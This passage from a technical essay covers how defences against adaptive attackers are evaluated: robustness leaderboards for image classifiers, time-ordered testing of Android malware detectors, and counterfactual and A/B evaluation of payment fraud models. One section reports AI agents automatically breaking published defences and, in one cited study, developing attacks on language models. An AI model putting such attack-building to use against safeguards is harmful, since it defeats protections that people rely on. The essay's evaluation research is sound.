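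RobustBench's maintainers try to combine the two approaches. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation on each picture, because AutoAttack is least reliable on these. They run AutoAttack on all other models, mark results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard shows two scores for each model, one under AutoAttack and one under the best attack known.

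MeanSparse, a defence added to an already trained model, shows why the second score is needed. In April 2026 the leaderboard listed both MeanSparse and its base model. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

| Pictures | Base model, best known attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
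| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add about 2 points in both cases. Under the best known attacks it adds nothing, and it ranks just below its own base model on both lists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still uses the old figure, naming MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

The second score depends on volunteers to build attacks. If nobody has built one for a model, its best known score is just its AutoAttack score, so two models can have the same score after very different amounts of effort to break them.

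### What the leaderboard measures in 2026

Bunzel counted 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 list, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leader in April 2026 was a 2024 model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The lack of newer models might mean that progress has stalled, or only that fewer people submit their work, and we can't tell which from the list.

The leader's score is about 27 points higher than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training in 2018. This gain is a rough figure because the attacks weren't the same. Better attacks since 2018 could only have lowered the older model's score, which would make the gain larger. But the 2024 model is also a very large network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. To find out how much of the gain comes from better defensive methods, somebody would have to train the same network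 on the same data using the 2018 method.

Defended classifiers also lose accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the size of that loss again depends on the baseline. Bunzel found that the 98 models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The second comparison comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the first also includes the difference between an ordinary network and the best one available. Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the models in the second comparison because no exact match was available. The gap was 7.9 points with exact matches alone, so the substitutes probably didn't distort the result much.

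### Proofs that need no attack

Measuring certified robustness does not require choosing attacks. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the limit will make the classifier get a particular picture wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which such a proof exists. If the proofs are correct, no future attack within the limit can reduce this score, so a certified score from 2019 is still valid today.

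Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. It would therefore be unfair to rank a model with 40% certified accuracy below one that scored 60% under attack, because the first may be more robust.

The two kinds of score are useful together when the certificate belongs to the new defence:

True gain ≥ certified accuracy of the new defence − attacked accuracy of the old defence

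If a new defence had a certified accuracy of 55% and the old one scored 47% under attack on the same pictures, the new one would be at least 8 points better, whatever attacks anyone invents later. Comparing two scores measured under attack can't guarantee a minimum improvement.

When Carlini and colleagues reviewed proofs of robustness in 2019, most worked only for networks designed to make proof possible, and the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better. Checking an ordinary network often took too much computing, even at a modest size. A certificate also covers only the test images and alterations within a chosen limit, so it gives no guarantee about the next image a user submits. RobustBench accepts certified models, but its maintainers refer readers who are mainly interested in proofs to other work.

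### Attacks built by AI agents

Tailored attacks are rare partly because they take so much work. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 papers that described suitably varied defences and came with public code, but after several hours of work on each they could get only 46 running.

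AutoAdvExBench tested whether language models, given tools for reading files and running code, could break 51 working versions of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images. The best agent on the real defences, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only about 13% of the real ones. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

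Those results are from March 2025, so they are probably a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working within a fixed computing budget developed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. If agents become equally good at attacking image defences, Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated will need revising.

It would also make it easier to produce scores that are both comparable and valid. A leaderboard could give the same agent the same budget for every defence, old and new, and let it design a separate attack for each. This would be close to the current-attack comparison and cost a few dollars per entry. The maintainers would have to retest the old defences whenever they upgraded the agent; otherwise, new defences would face a stronger attacker than the old ones had.

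However, an equal budget wouldn't guarantee an equally good attack. In the 2025 tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A leaderboard based on these agents' attacks would have listed those 16 defences as robust and understated how much any newer defence improved on them.

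## Malware detectors tested on programs written after their training

Researchers can test malware detectors against real attacks because criminals keep releasing malicious programs and archives keep dated copies. The detectors in this section learn from labelled examples to tell malware from harmless software. Researchers can train a detector on apps from 2014, then measure how well it classifies apps from 2015 and 2016. This fills in one row of the attack-defence grid, where the defence stays the same while the attacks get newer.

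Most researchers used to test differently, and some of their scores made malware detection look like a solved problem. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested three published Android malware detectors to see how much the testing method had inflated the results. They took 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive, and kept the share of malware at about 10%. They labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products at once, and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products.

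The first detector, DREBIN, looks for features such as the permissions an app requests and gives each one a weight. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network. MaMaDroid models how the functions in an app's code call one another.

### Two ways to inflate a score

The usual test is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have used every part as the test set. If the apps span three years, a detector may be trained on apps from December 2016 and tested on one from January 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and training on one variant may be enough for a detector to recognise many others. Shuffling puts a member of almost every family into the training data, but a detector in real use also encounters families that didn't exist when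 it was trained.

The second problem is the share of malware in the test. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. (One minus recall is the share that gets through, which is the attack success rate here.) The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take an invented detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps:

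| Test set | Malware caught | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malware, 900 harmless | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 900 malware, 100 harmless | 720 | 180 | 5 | 0.89 |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the second test contains few harmless apps that it could mistake for malware. The MaMaDroid paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware.

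A high share of malware can also hide ageing, because a program that calls every app malware will then score well. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, such a program would have scored 0.95. DREBIN scored 0.98 on shuffled apps and 0.94 on apps in date order, so it seemed hardly to age.

To avoid both problems, the researchers set three constraints:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
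2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from that same period.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. Estimates for Android ran from 6% to 19%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

The second constraint matters because a detector can otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting system functions that Android added later. Breaking it raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The mismatch lowered DREBIN's score from 0.47 to 0.30 in that comparison, so mismatched dates can make a score too low as well as too high.

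### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces a score for each month. To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT), which averages the scores of neighbouring periods and then averages the results:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of periods and f(k) is the score in period k. Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in four successive quarters. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. They add up to 1.80, and dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.60.

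A second detector that scores 0.60 in every quarter has the same AUT. A company that retrains each quarter should prefer the first detector, but one that can't retrain should probably prefer the second. Reports should therefore include the individual quarterly scores alongside the AUT.

### What happened to the published detectors

The table compares each detector's F1 on shuffled apps with its AUT when it was trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones without any update. The first three rows come from the 2018 study and the last two from the extended version.

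| Detector | Test period | Shuffled | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2016 | Similar to DREBIN | 0.64 |
| DREBIN | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The three detectors' ranking also depends on how they are tested. MaMaDroid ranked first on the best scores reported in the original papers. When the apps were shuffled and included a realistic share of malware, DREBIN and DeepDrebin scored about the same and MaMaDroid scored lower. When the detectors were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, DeepDrebin ranked first.

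Pendlebury and colleagues called DeepDrebin the most robust of the three detectors over time, but warned that this might not hold for neural networks in general. Kan and colleagues again found it ahead of DREBIN over two years, by 0.64 to 0.61, but the two were level over four years, so they withdrew the claim that DeepDrebin ages better. By the last three months of 2018, both detectors scored below 0.15.

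### Which version of the old detector to beat

Leaving a detector unchanged for two years is a good way to measure how fast it ages, and it suits users who can't afford updates. But it is a poor baseline for judging a new detector, because most companies would have updated the old one. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore also retrained the detectors every month, first with labels for all the new apps and then with labels for only a few. In the second version, called active learning, analysts label the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence.

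| New apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | DREBIN (AUT) | MaMaDroid (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Full retraining added 0.24 to DREBIN's score without any change to its method. A new detector trained on recent apps could beat the unchanged DREBIN by that much just because its data were newer. More than half of the improvement came from the first 709 labels. Pendlebury and colleagues quote an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine days, and labelling everything would take 900 days, which is longer than the test. The realistic baseline is therefore an old detector updated with a limited number of labels.

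Recent work still uses unchanged baselines. *Moirae* (2026) presents a detector built from AI agents that monitor an app as it runs, and compares it with detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. By 2021 one of these, CL-Malware, had fallen from 92% accuracy to about 62%, while Moirae was at about 91%. Retraining CL-Malware each year would probably close some of that 29-point gap. Moirae needed no malware examples of its own, but if the general-purpose models behind its agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test.

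Rival methods also need equal numbers of labels. In the table above, MaMaDroid with 3,589 labels beats DREBIN with none, by 0.615 to 0.577. A researcher who compared those two results could announce that MaMaDroid was better, although DREBIN wins at every equal budget. Equal budgets did not always produce one winner, however. Kan and colleagues repeated the exercise with DREBIN and DeepDrebin and found that the better detector depended on both the budget and the length of the test:

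| New apps labelled each month | DREBIN, two years | DeepDrebin, two years | DREBIN, four years | DeepDrebin, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 0.636 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 10% | 0.808 | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| All | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

With 10% of apps labelled, DREBIN was ahead by 0.05 over two years but behind by 0.05 over four. Several other gaps are below 0.02, the smallest difference Kan and colleagues treat as notable when comparing the two detectors period by period.

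Maintaining a detector can take human effort other than labelling. In the 2018 study, DREBIN's score rose to 0.717 without any labels when the detector set aside the apps it was least sure about for a person to check. Using 709 labels achieved about the same score, but setting apps aside left 10,283 of them waiting for inspection.

Tuning requires no extra labels, and it can change a comparison just as much. Pendlebury and colleagues adjusted the share of malware in the training data, which the third constraint leaves free, and MaMaDroid's score without updates rose from 0.317 to 0.527, while DREBIN's rose only from 0.577 to 0.622. Most of the original gap was therefore due to MaMaDroid's poor settings. But tuning also increased the number of harmless apps MaMaDroid flagged from 274 to 4,160, out of roughly 65,000. The tuned detectors missed similar amounts of malware, but DREBIN flagged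 only 2,156 harmless apps, so it was still the better of the two.

Retraining was also easier in these tests than it would be in practice, so the scores for retrained detectors are probably somewhat too high. VirusTotal's verdicts on an app take about a year to settle, but the retrained detectors were given the settled labels within a month. A company would have to use provisional labels or wait.

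### Ordinary change and deliberate evasion

Every attack in these tests was static. Malware writers in 2015 were trying to get past the antivirus products of the day and probably weren't thinking about research prototypes. *TIF* (2025), which proposes a way to make detectors age more slowly, calls this kind of change in malware natural drift. It distinguishes drift from attacks by someone who knows how the detector works, which it leaves to future work.

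Natural drift occurs as Android changes, developers adopt new code libraries, and criminals find new ways to make money. Some changes are disguises meant to fool other products that also happen to work on the tested detector. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain et al., 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, a malicious app that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app lists its permissions and components. DREBIN takes many of its features from that file, so the trick might work against it even if SoumniBot's developers didn't know DREBIN existed.

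Haque and colleagues' results suggest that changes in malware matter more than changes in harmless apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and left them unchanged. Their best initial detector missed about 2% of malware at first, 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025, while the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from about 3% to 1%. But these figures don't separate the effect of evasion from that of new kinds of malware.

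The labels also miss some evasion. If an app permanently fools every antivirus product, it is labelled harmless, and catching it counts as a false positive. The malware in the test therefore excludes the most successful evaders.

A fall in a detector's score may thus overstate how much attackers have learned about evading it, and understate what they could do if they tried. Adaptive attacks on image classifiers often succeeded where standard ones had failed, and somebody with a copy of DREBIN could likewise keep altering an app until it passed. To separate evasion from changes in Android and in criminals' aims, researchers could take malware from 2014 and let attackers disguise it from a 2014 detector without changing what it does. Any extra misses would then be due to evasion.

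Pendlebury and colleagues accept that their test doesn't cover such attackers. They describe a deliberate attack as an artificial worst case of drift, and argue that researchers must fix the biases in ordinary tests before they can realistically evaluate defences against such attacks. They also note that many organisations lack the money to label apps and retrain often, so it matters how long a detector keeps working without retraining.

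The unchanged DREBIN caught only about 48% of malware on average over the two years. This supports using the test as a first hurdle, because a detector that misses half of ordinary malware is inadequate even when nobody is targeting it. Doing well on the test is much weaker evidence about a detector, since nobody in the test was trying to beat it.

### Longer records

The decline also appears in newer, larger collections. Haque and colleagues gathered just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing, and tested four common learning methods on the same kind of features as DREBIN. LightGBM and XGBoost combine many small decision trees, and the linear method is the one DREBIN uses. The table gives F1 scores.

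| Method | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
| Neural network | 0.972 | 0.566 | 0.476 |
| XGBoost | 0.971 | 0.558 | 0.428 |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.529 | 0.419 |

The order hardly changes. The top two methods swap places, but the gap between them is too small to be meaningful when scores vary so much from year to year. The linear method does not always come last, though. On API Graph, an older collection, the same researchers found it second of the four in the latest period.

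The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, contrary to the third constraint, but couldn't find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017 and again from 2023 to 2024, and part of both falls may come from the smaller share of malware. That smaller share can't explain the rise in missed malware, because recall doesn't depend on it. Scores also recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022.

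Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also found in *McNdroid* that detectors got worse as the gap between training and testing grew. Over long gaps, detectors that combined several types of feature did better than those using only the best single type.

Detector rankings are much less stable than the decline. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on two collections, API Graph and Transcendent, which cover the same years and both satisfy the three constraints. All five detectors scored higher on API Graph. DeepDrebin's average AUT was slightly higher than DREBIN's on API Graph (0.90 to 0.88) but slightly lower on Transcendent (0.70 to 0.72).

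The choice of training year affected the results even within one collection. On Transcendent, a detector called MalScan had an AUT of 0.45 when trained on programs from 2014 and tested on those from 2015, well below DREBIN's 0.71. When both were trained on programs from 2017 and tested on those from 2018, MalScan scored 0.83 and DREBIN 0.80. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, and recommend repeating the test from several starting years and reporting the average AUT with its spread. The 2018 study used only one starting year, so its small gap between DREBIN and DeepDrebin could easily have been luck. DREBIN's lead of 0.26 over MaMaDroid is harder to attribute to luck, though tuning had already removed much of that lead.

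The dates are another weak point. Both versions of *TESSERACT* dated each app by a timestamp inside its code. Kan and colleagues checked 25,000 apps and found that these dates matched VirusTotal's records. But Chow and colleagues warn that attackers can easily change the timestamp and that Android's development tools stopped recording it by default after 2016. Old malware also circulates for years, so users may encounter an app long after it was written. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date when the app appeared in an app store.

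They also found a source of error that none of the three constraints covers. If the harmless apps come from one app store and the malware from others, a detector can learn to recognise the store. In one such test the best detector scored 0.94, but its score fell to 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources of the malware and the harmless apps in the test set.

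## Payment fraud controls that change what can be observed

Payment firms keep a record of every payment, including the ones they block. But when a firm blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder complains, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. The outcomes available for testing a new fraud model therefore depend on which payments the old model blocked. Testing in date order, as with malware detectors, doesn't solve this, because the later records are also missing the outcomes of blocked payments.

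In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud at the online payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a firm that trains a model on payments from January to September 2013 and checks it on October's. The firm leaves out November and December because cardholders need time to notice and dispute a charge. It then starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a second model in the same way on 2014 data, and the second model looks much worse. The first model had been blocking fraud throughout 2014, so the second model's records contained mainly the fraud that the first had missed. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat says this doesn't explain such a large drop.

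### One new model, three scores

Suppose the old model blocks 10,000 payments in a month and lets through 2,000 fraudulent ones. The firm then runs a new model on the same month's records. The new model would have blocked 8,000 of the 10,000, plus 1,500 payments that the old one let through, of which 800 were fraudulent. The recall of each model, meaning the share of fraud it catches, depends on what the firm assumes about the blocked payments:

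| Treatment of the 10,000 blocked payments | Old model's recall | New model's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0% (0 of 2,000) | 40% (800 of 2,000) |
| Count them all as fraud | 83.3% (10,000 of 12,000) | 73.3% (8,800 of 12,000) |
| Estimate how many were fraud | 75% (6,000 of 8,000) | 82.5% (6,600 of 8,000) |

If the firm leaves the blocked payments out, the old model can't score above zero, because the only fraud left in the data is fraud it missed. If the firm counts them all as fraud, every disagreement over a blocked payment counts against the new model, even when the payment was legitimate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which simulates fraud models retrained over several rounds, points out that later models also learn from these wrong labels.

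### Releasing a few payments at random

To get the estimate in the last row, the firm needs to let some payments through that it would normally block. Say it picks 500 of the 10,000 at random, releases them, and waits for disputes. If 300 prove fraudulent, the firm can estimate that 60% of all the flagged payments were, or about 6,000. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

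or about 430 payments either way.

The same 500 payments can be used to score the new model. Suppose it would have blocked 400 of them, including 290 of the 300 fraudulent ones. Each released payment represents 20, so the new model would have caught about 5,800 of the 6,000 frauds. Adding the other 800 brings the total to 6,600. It would also have blocked about 2,900 legitimate payments, compared with 4,000 for the old model. The attack success rate falls from 25% to 17.5%, and the false-positive rate also falls.

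The difference between the models is more certain than either total. The new model catches 800 frauds that the old one missed, all of which the firm observed directly. It misses about 200 that the old one caught, an estimate based on the ten released frauds that it would have missed. The margin of error on those 200 is about 120, so the net gain is 600, give or take 120, even though the estimate of 6,000 could be off by 430.

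The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which covers cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA). At that average, the 300 released frauds would cost €22,800. In return, the firm gets its estimate, and 200 legitimate customers can make purchases that it would otherwise have refused. Halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many releases and allow about €91,000 of fraud.

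Manapat suggests spending this money where it buys the most information. The firm releases many payments that score just above the threshold, where it is least sure, and very few that score near 100. It then weights each released payment by one divided by its probability of release, which is called inverse-probability weighting. Here are the five payments in his example:

| Score | Probability of letting it through | Outcome | Weight |
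|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 30% | Still blocked, so unknown | None |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Legitimate | 4 |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so blocking above 50 has an estimated precision of 56%. Fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would keep recall at 83% and increase precision to 100%. The firm can calculate this without having used the new threshold, and it can score any number of new models on the same table. Four observed outcomes are far too few for a real decision. To find the margin of error on a real table, Manapat recommends drawing rows from it at random, with repeats allowed, to make a new table of the same size, then recalculating precision and recall, and doing this about 1,000 times to see how much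 the results vary.

Very small release probabilities make estimates unstable. If a firm releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, a single released payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a moving 90-day window jumped up and down as such payments entered and left the window. A firm can release more of the high-scoring payments or cap the weights, as *PinSieve* (2026) does when it estimates how many bad items a content-checking system lets through. Capping makes the estimate steadier but tends to undercount whatever the capped payments represent. *PinSieve* also reports unweighted figures as a check.

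The firm also has to decide what counts as one release. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it again nine times. If each of the ten tries has its own 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so weights that assume a 5% chance are wrong. Manapat's answer is to make one random decision for the whole checkout session.

Even with a perfect release scheme, the comparison probably favours the new model, because the attackers in the records had adapted to the old model but not to the new one.

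### Estimates without random release

Some firms won't knowingly let fraud through, so they release none of the payments they block. In the example, such a firm couldn't tell from its records how many of the 10,000 blocked payments were fraudulent. The number could be anything from none to all of them, so the old model's recall could be anywhere from 0% to 83%. The firm has to make assumptions to narrow that range.

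One approach is to train a model on the payments with known outcomes and use it to predict the rest. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this reject inference by extrapolation. Another is to estimate from the records how likely each payment was to be allowed, and weight the allowed payments accordingly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two in a doubly robust estimate, so called because it is still accurate if one of the two models is wrong. Both approaches assume that blocked and allowed payments with the same recorded features would have turned out alike on average. They also need some allowed payments of every kind, which a firm that blocks everything above 50 doesn't have.

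The first assumption fails if a human reviewer blocked payments for reasons that nobody recorded, such as a suspicious phone call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range of possible answers. A medical simulation in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. Weighting by the recorded feature alone made no difference to a model's poor predictions, but weighting by the factor that determined who got tested restored some of its accuracy. Random release avoids the problem because the firm sets the release probabilities itself.

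Differences between reviewers can partly replace random release. If the firm assigns doubtful payments to reviewers at random, the lenient ones will allow some that the strict ones would have blocked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this variation to train a model. The variation provides no information about payments that every reviewer blocks. Some earlier studies assumed that such cases would have turned out badly.

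Insurers have the opposite gap in their records, since they learn whether the claims they investigate are fraudulent but know little about those they pay without investigating. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that investigating only the claims with the highest predicted risk can stop a model from learning the true fraud rates. They propose choosing claims partly at random.

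### Running both models at once

A firm can test a new model on live fraud with an A/B test, which randomly splits traffic between the new model and the old one. Both models then face the same data breaches, holiday sales and new tricks, so changes in attacks over time affect both groups alike. This is close to the current-attack comparison, except that real fraudsters choose their own methods and budgets and may not yet have adapted to the new model.

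The firm doesn't need to know which blocked payments were fraudulent, because random division gives both groups about the same number of fraudulent and legitimate payments. If the new model's group has 1,000 fewer completed frauds, the new model stopped about 1,000 more. If that group has 500 more completed legitimate purchases, the new model wrongly blocked about 500 fewer.

Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, used this method to test a system at Meta that chooses among several responses to suspicious accounts, such as blocking a request or showing a puzzle that is hard for bots. Compared with hand-written rules, the system cut scraping, the automated copying of users' data, by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, without reducing legitimate use. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to how mature the old and new systems were on each platform. Random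 division makes the comparison fair, but the size of the gain still depends on how good the old rules were.

A platform can also apply its defensive rules to most users but not to a small "holdout" group, as Stein, Chen and Mangla describe in *Facebook Immune System* (2011). Engineers can then check, for instance, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled as unwanted. Since the holdout group gets the spam, the platform has good reason to keep it small.

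### When fraudsters move between the groups

An A/B test relies on neither group affecting the other. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (2017) warns that the simple difference between the groups is then invalid.

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a week, of which the old model lets through 40% and the new one 20%. A full launch would therefore cut successful fraud from 4,000 to 2,000 a week, or by 50%. The firm first tests the new model on half of its accounts. Depending on what fraudsters do, it could see any of these results:

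| What fraudsters do | Successes against the old model | Successes against the new model | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 2,000 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 50% |
| Move to accounts with the old model | 3,200 of 8,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 88% |
| Learn from one group and attack the other | 2,000 of 5,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 | 25% |

In the second row, fraudsters have noticed that some accounts are easier to use. The new model seems to cut fraud by 88%, but total fraud during the test is 3,600, only 10% less than before. After a full launch, fraudsters would have no weaker group to move to.

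In the third row, fraudsters test stolen cards in the weaker group to find out which still work, then use those cards in the other group. This makes the new model look worse than it would after a full launch, when fraudsters could no longer test cards against the old model. The opposite error is possible if the new model covers only 5% of accounts, because few fraudsters will bother to study it, and some of its advantage may disappear once it covers everyone.

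Researchers have measured a similar effect in online advertising. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports that advertisers bid differently when everyone has the old system, when everyone has the new one, and when a test mixes the two, and that the resulting bias was unpredictable. A firm deciding whether to launch wants to compare the first two cases, but a mixed test doesn't measure either of them.

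Counting successes per attempt helps with the second row, where the rates are still 40% and 20%. But the firm can only count attempts if it knows how many blocked payments were fraudulent, so it has to release a random sample of blocked payments in both groups. The rates can also be misleading if the most skilled fraudsters are the ones who move.

Firms can also look for interference by expanding the test in stages. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a check to run as the new system receives a larger share of traffic. If the gap between the groups changes as the share grows, the groups may be affecting each other. With fraud, though, the gap may also change because the attacks changed between stages. A firm that operates in several similar regions could instead use a different share in each at the same time.

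Firms can also make it harder to tell the groups apart. Stein and colleagues describe letting a suspected phisher see their own messages as usual while hiding them from the intended victims. This is less practical for payments, since a fraudster soon learns whether the goods have arrived.

Even if fraudsters don't adapt, the old and new models can affect each other if the firm retrains both on data from both groups. Each model then also learns from payments that the other let through. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) deals with this problem. The simplest precaution is to freeze both models during the test, or to train each only on its own group's data.

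### What to randomise

The amount of interference depends on what the firm assigns at random.

| Unit | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The largest number of units | A fraudster can retry until a payment reaches the weaker model |
| Account | Each customer gets consistent treatment | A fraudster can use many accounts and keep the ones that work |
| Merchant | Retrying at the same shop doesn't change the model | Shops differ greatly, and fraud can move between them |
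| Period | Nobody can choose between two models on the same day | Attacks vary from day to day, and fraudsters can wait |

Randomising by payment can make a new model look effective when it would prevent no fraud. Suppose fraudsters keep trying each stolen card until it works, and each try is independent. The new model's group will show half as many successes per attempt, as before. But after a full launch, every card would still work eventually, and the average number of tries would only rise from 2.5 to 5. The extra tries may be useful if banks cancel cards after several failures, but that is a different benefit from the one the test seems to show.

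Larger units reduce this problem but give noisier results. Stripe's *How we built it* says about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A firm would need about 350,000 independent payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 frauds per 10,000 payments to 8. Fraud that arrives in campaigns isn't independent, so the firm would need more payments than that. If it randomises by merchant, one campaign against one large shop can decide the result.

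Comparing time periods has the same difficulty. Stein and colleagues show a phishing attack that grew until Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. If a firm switches models every day, an attack of that length can happen entirely while one model is running. Over many switches this evens out, but fraudsters may also use on Tuesday what they learned on Monday.

For most firms, the best compromise is probably to link accounts that share a card, device or delivery address, and assign each linked group to one model. Fraudsters can still avoid the links, but doing so takes more effort than opening another account.

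None of these designs measures fraud that moves to other firms. Stein and colleagues observed that spammers generally go to the channel with the least protection and the widest reach. If fraudsters choose shops the same way, a firm's test can correctly show that a new model halved fraud at that firm, even as a competitor's losses rise. To find out whether total fraud has fallen, somebody has to measure it across the whole payment system.

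### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a counterfeit much harder to use. The EBA and ECB say the worldwide adoption of EMV, the technical standard for chip cards, has helped to limit counterfeiting.

Their figures for all EEA countries begin in 2022, long after most European banks had introduced chips, so they show where card fraud happens now but not how it changed. In 2024 they looked like this:

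| | In person | Remote, mostly online |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card spending | 72% | 28% |
| Share of card fraud by value | 17% | 83% |
| Fraud per €100,000 spent | €7 | €91 |

Counterfeit cards made up 11% of in-person fraud, or about €24 million. This was about 2% of the €1.3 billion in total card fraud.

These numbers fit the idea that chips drove fraudsters online, but they don't prove it. Remote fraud would have grown anyway as people bought more online, and remote payments may always have been easier to abuse. Comparing counterfeiting alone before and after chips can't show whether fraud moved online either, because every euro of fraud that disappeared from shops would count as prevented, even if the same criminals were now using stolen card numbers online.

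### Authentication and deceived payers

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has since made strong customer authentication a general requirement for electronic payments. Payers must prove their identity in at least two ways, for instance with a password and a code sent to their phone. Some payments, such as small contactless purchases, are exempt.

Reported payment fraud in the EEA rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024, to €4.2 billion, but stayed at about 0.002% of the total value of payments. Both are own-date comparisons, and the share is closer to the risk per payment. However, a rate rounded to 0.002% could be anything from 0.0015% to 0.0025%, so the actual rate could have changed a lot without changing the rounded figure.

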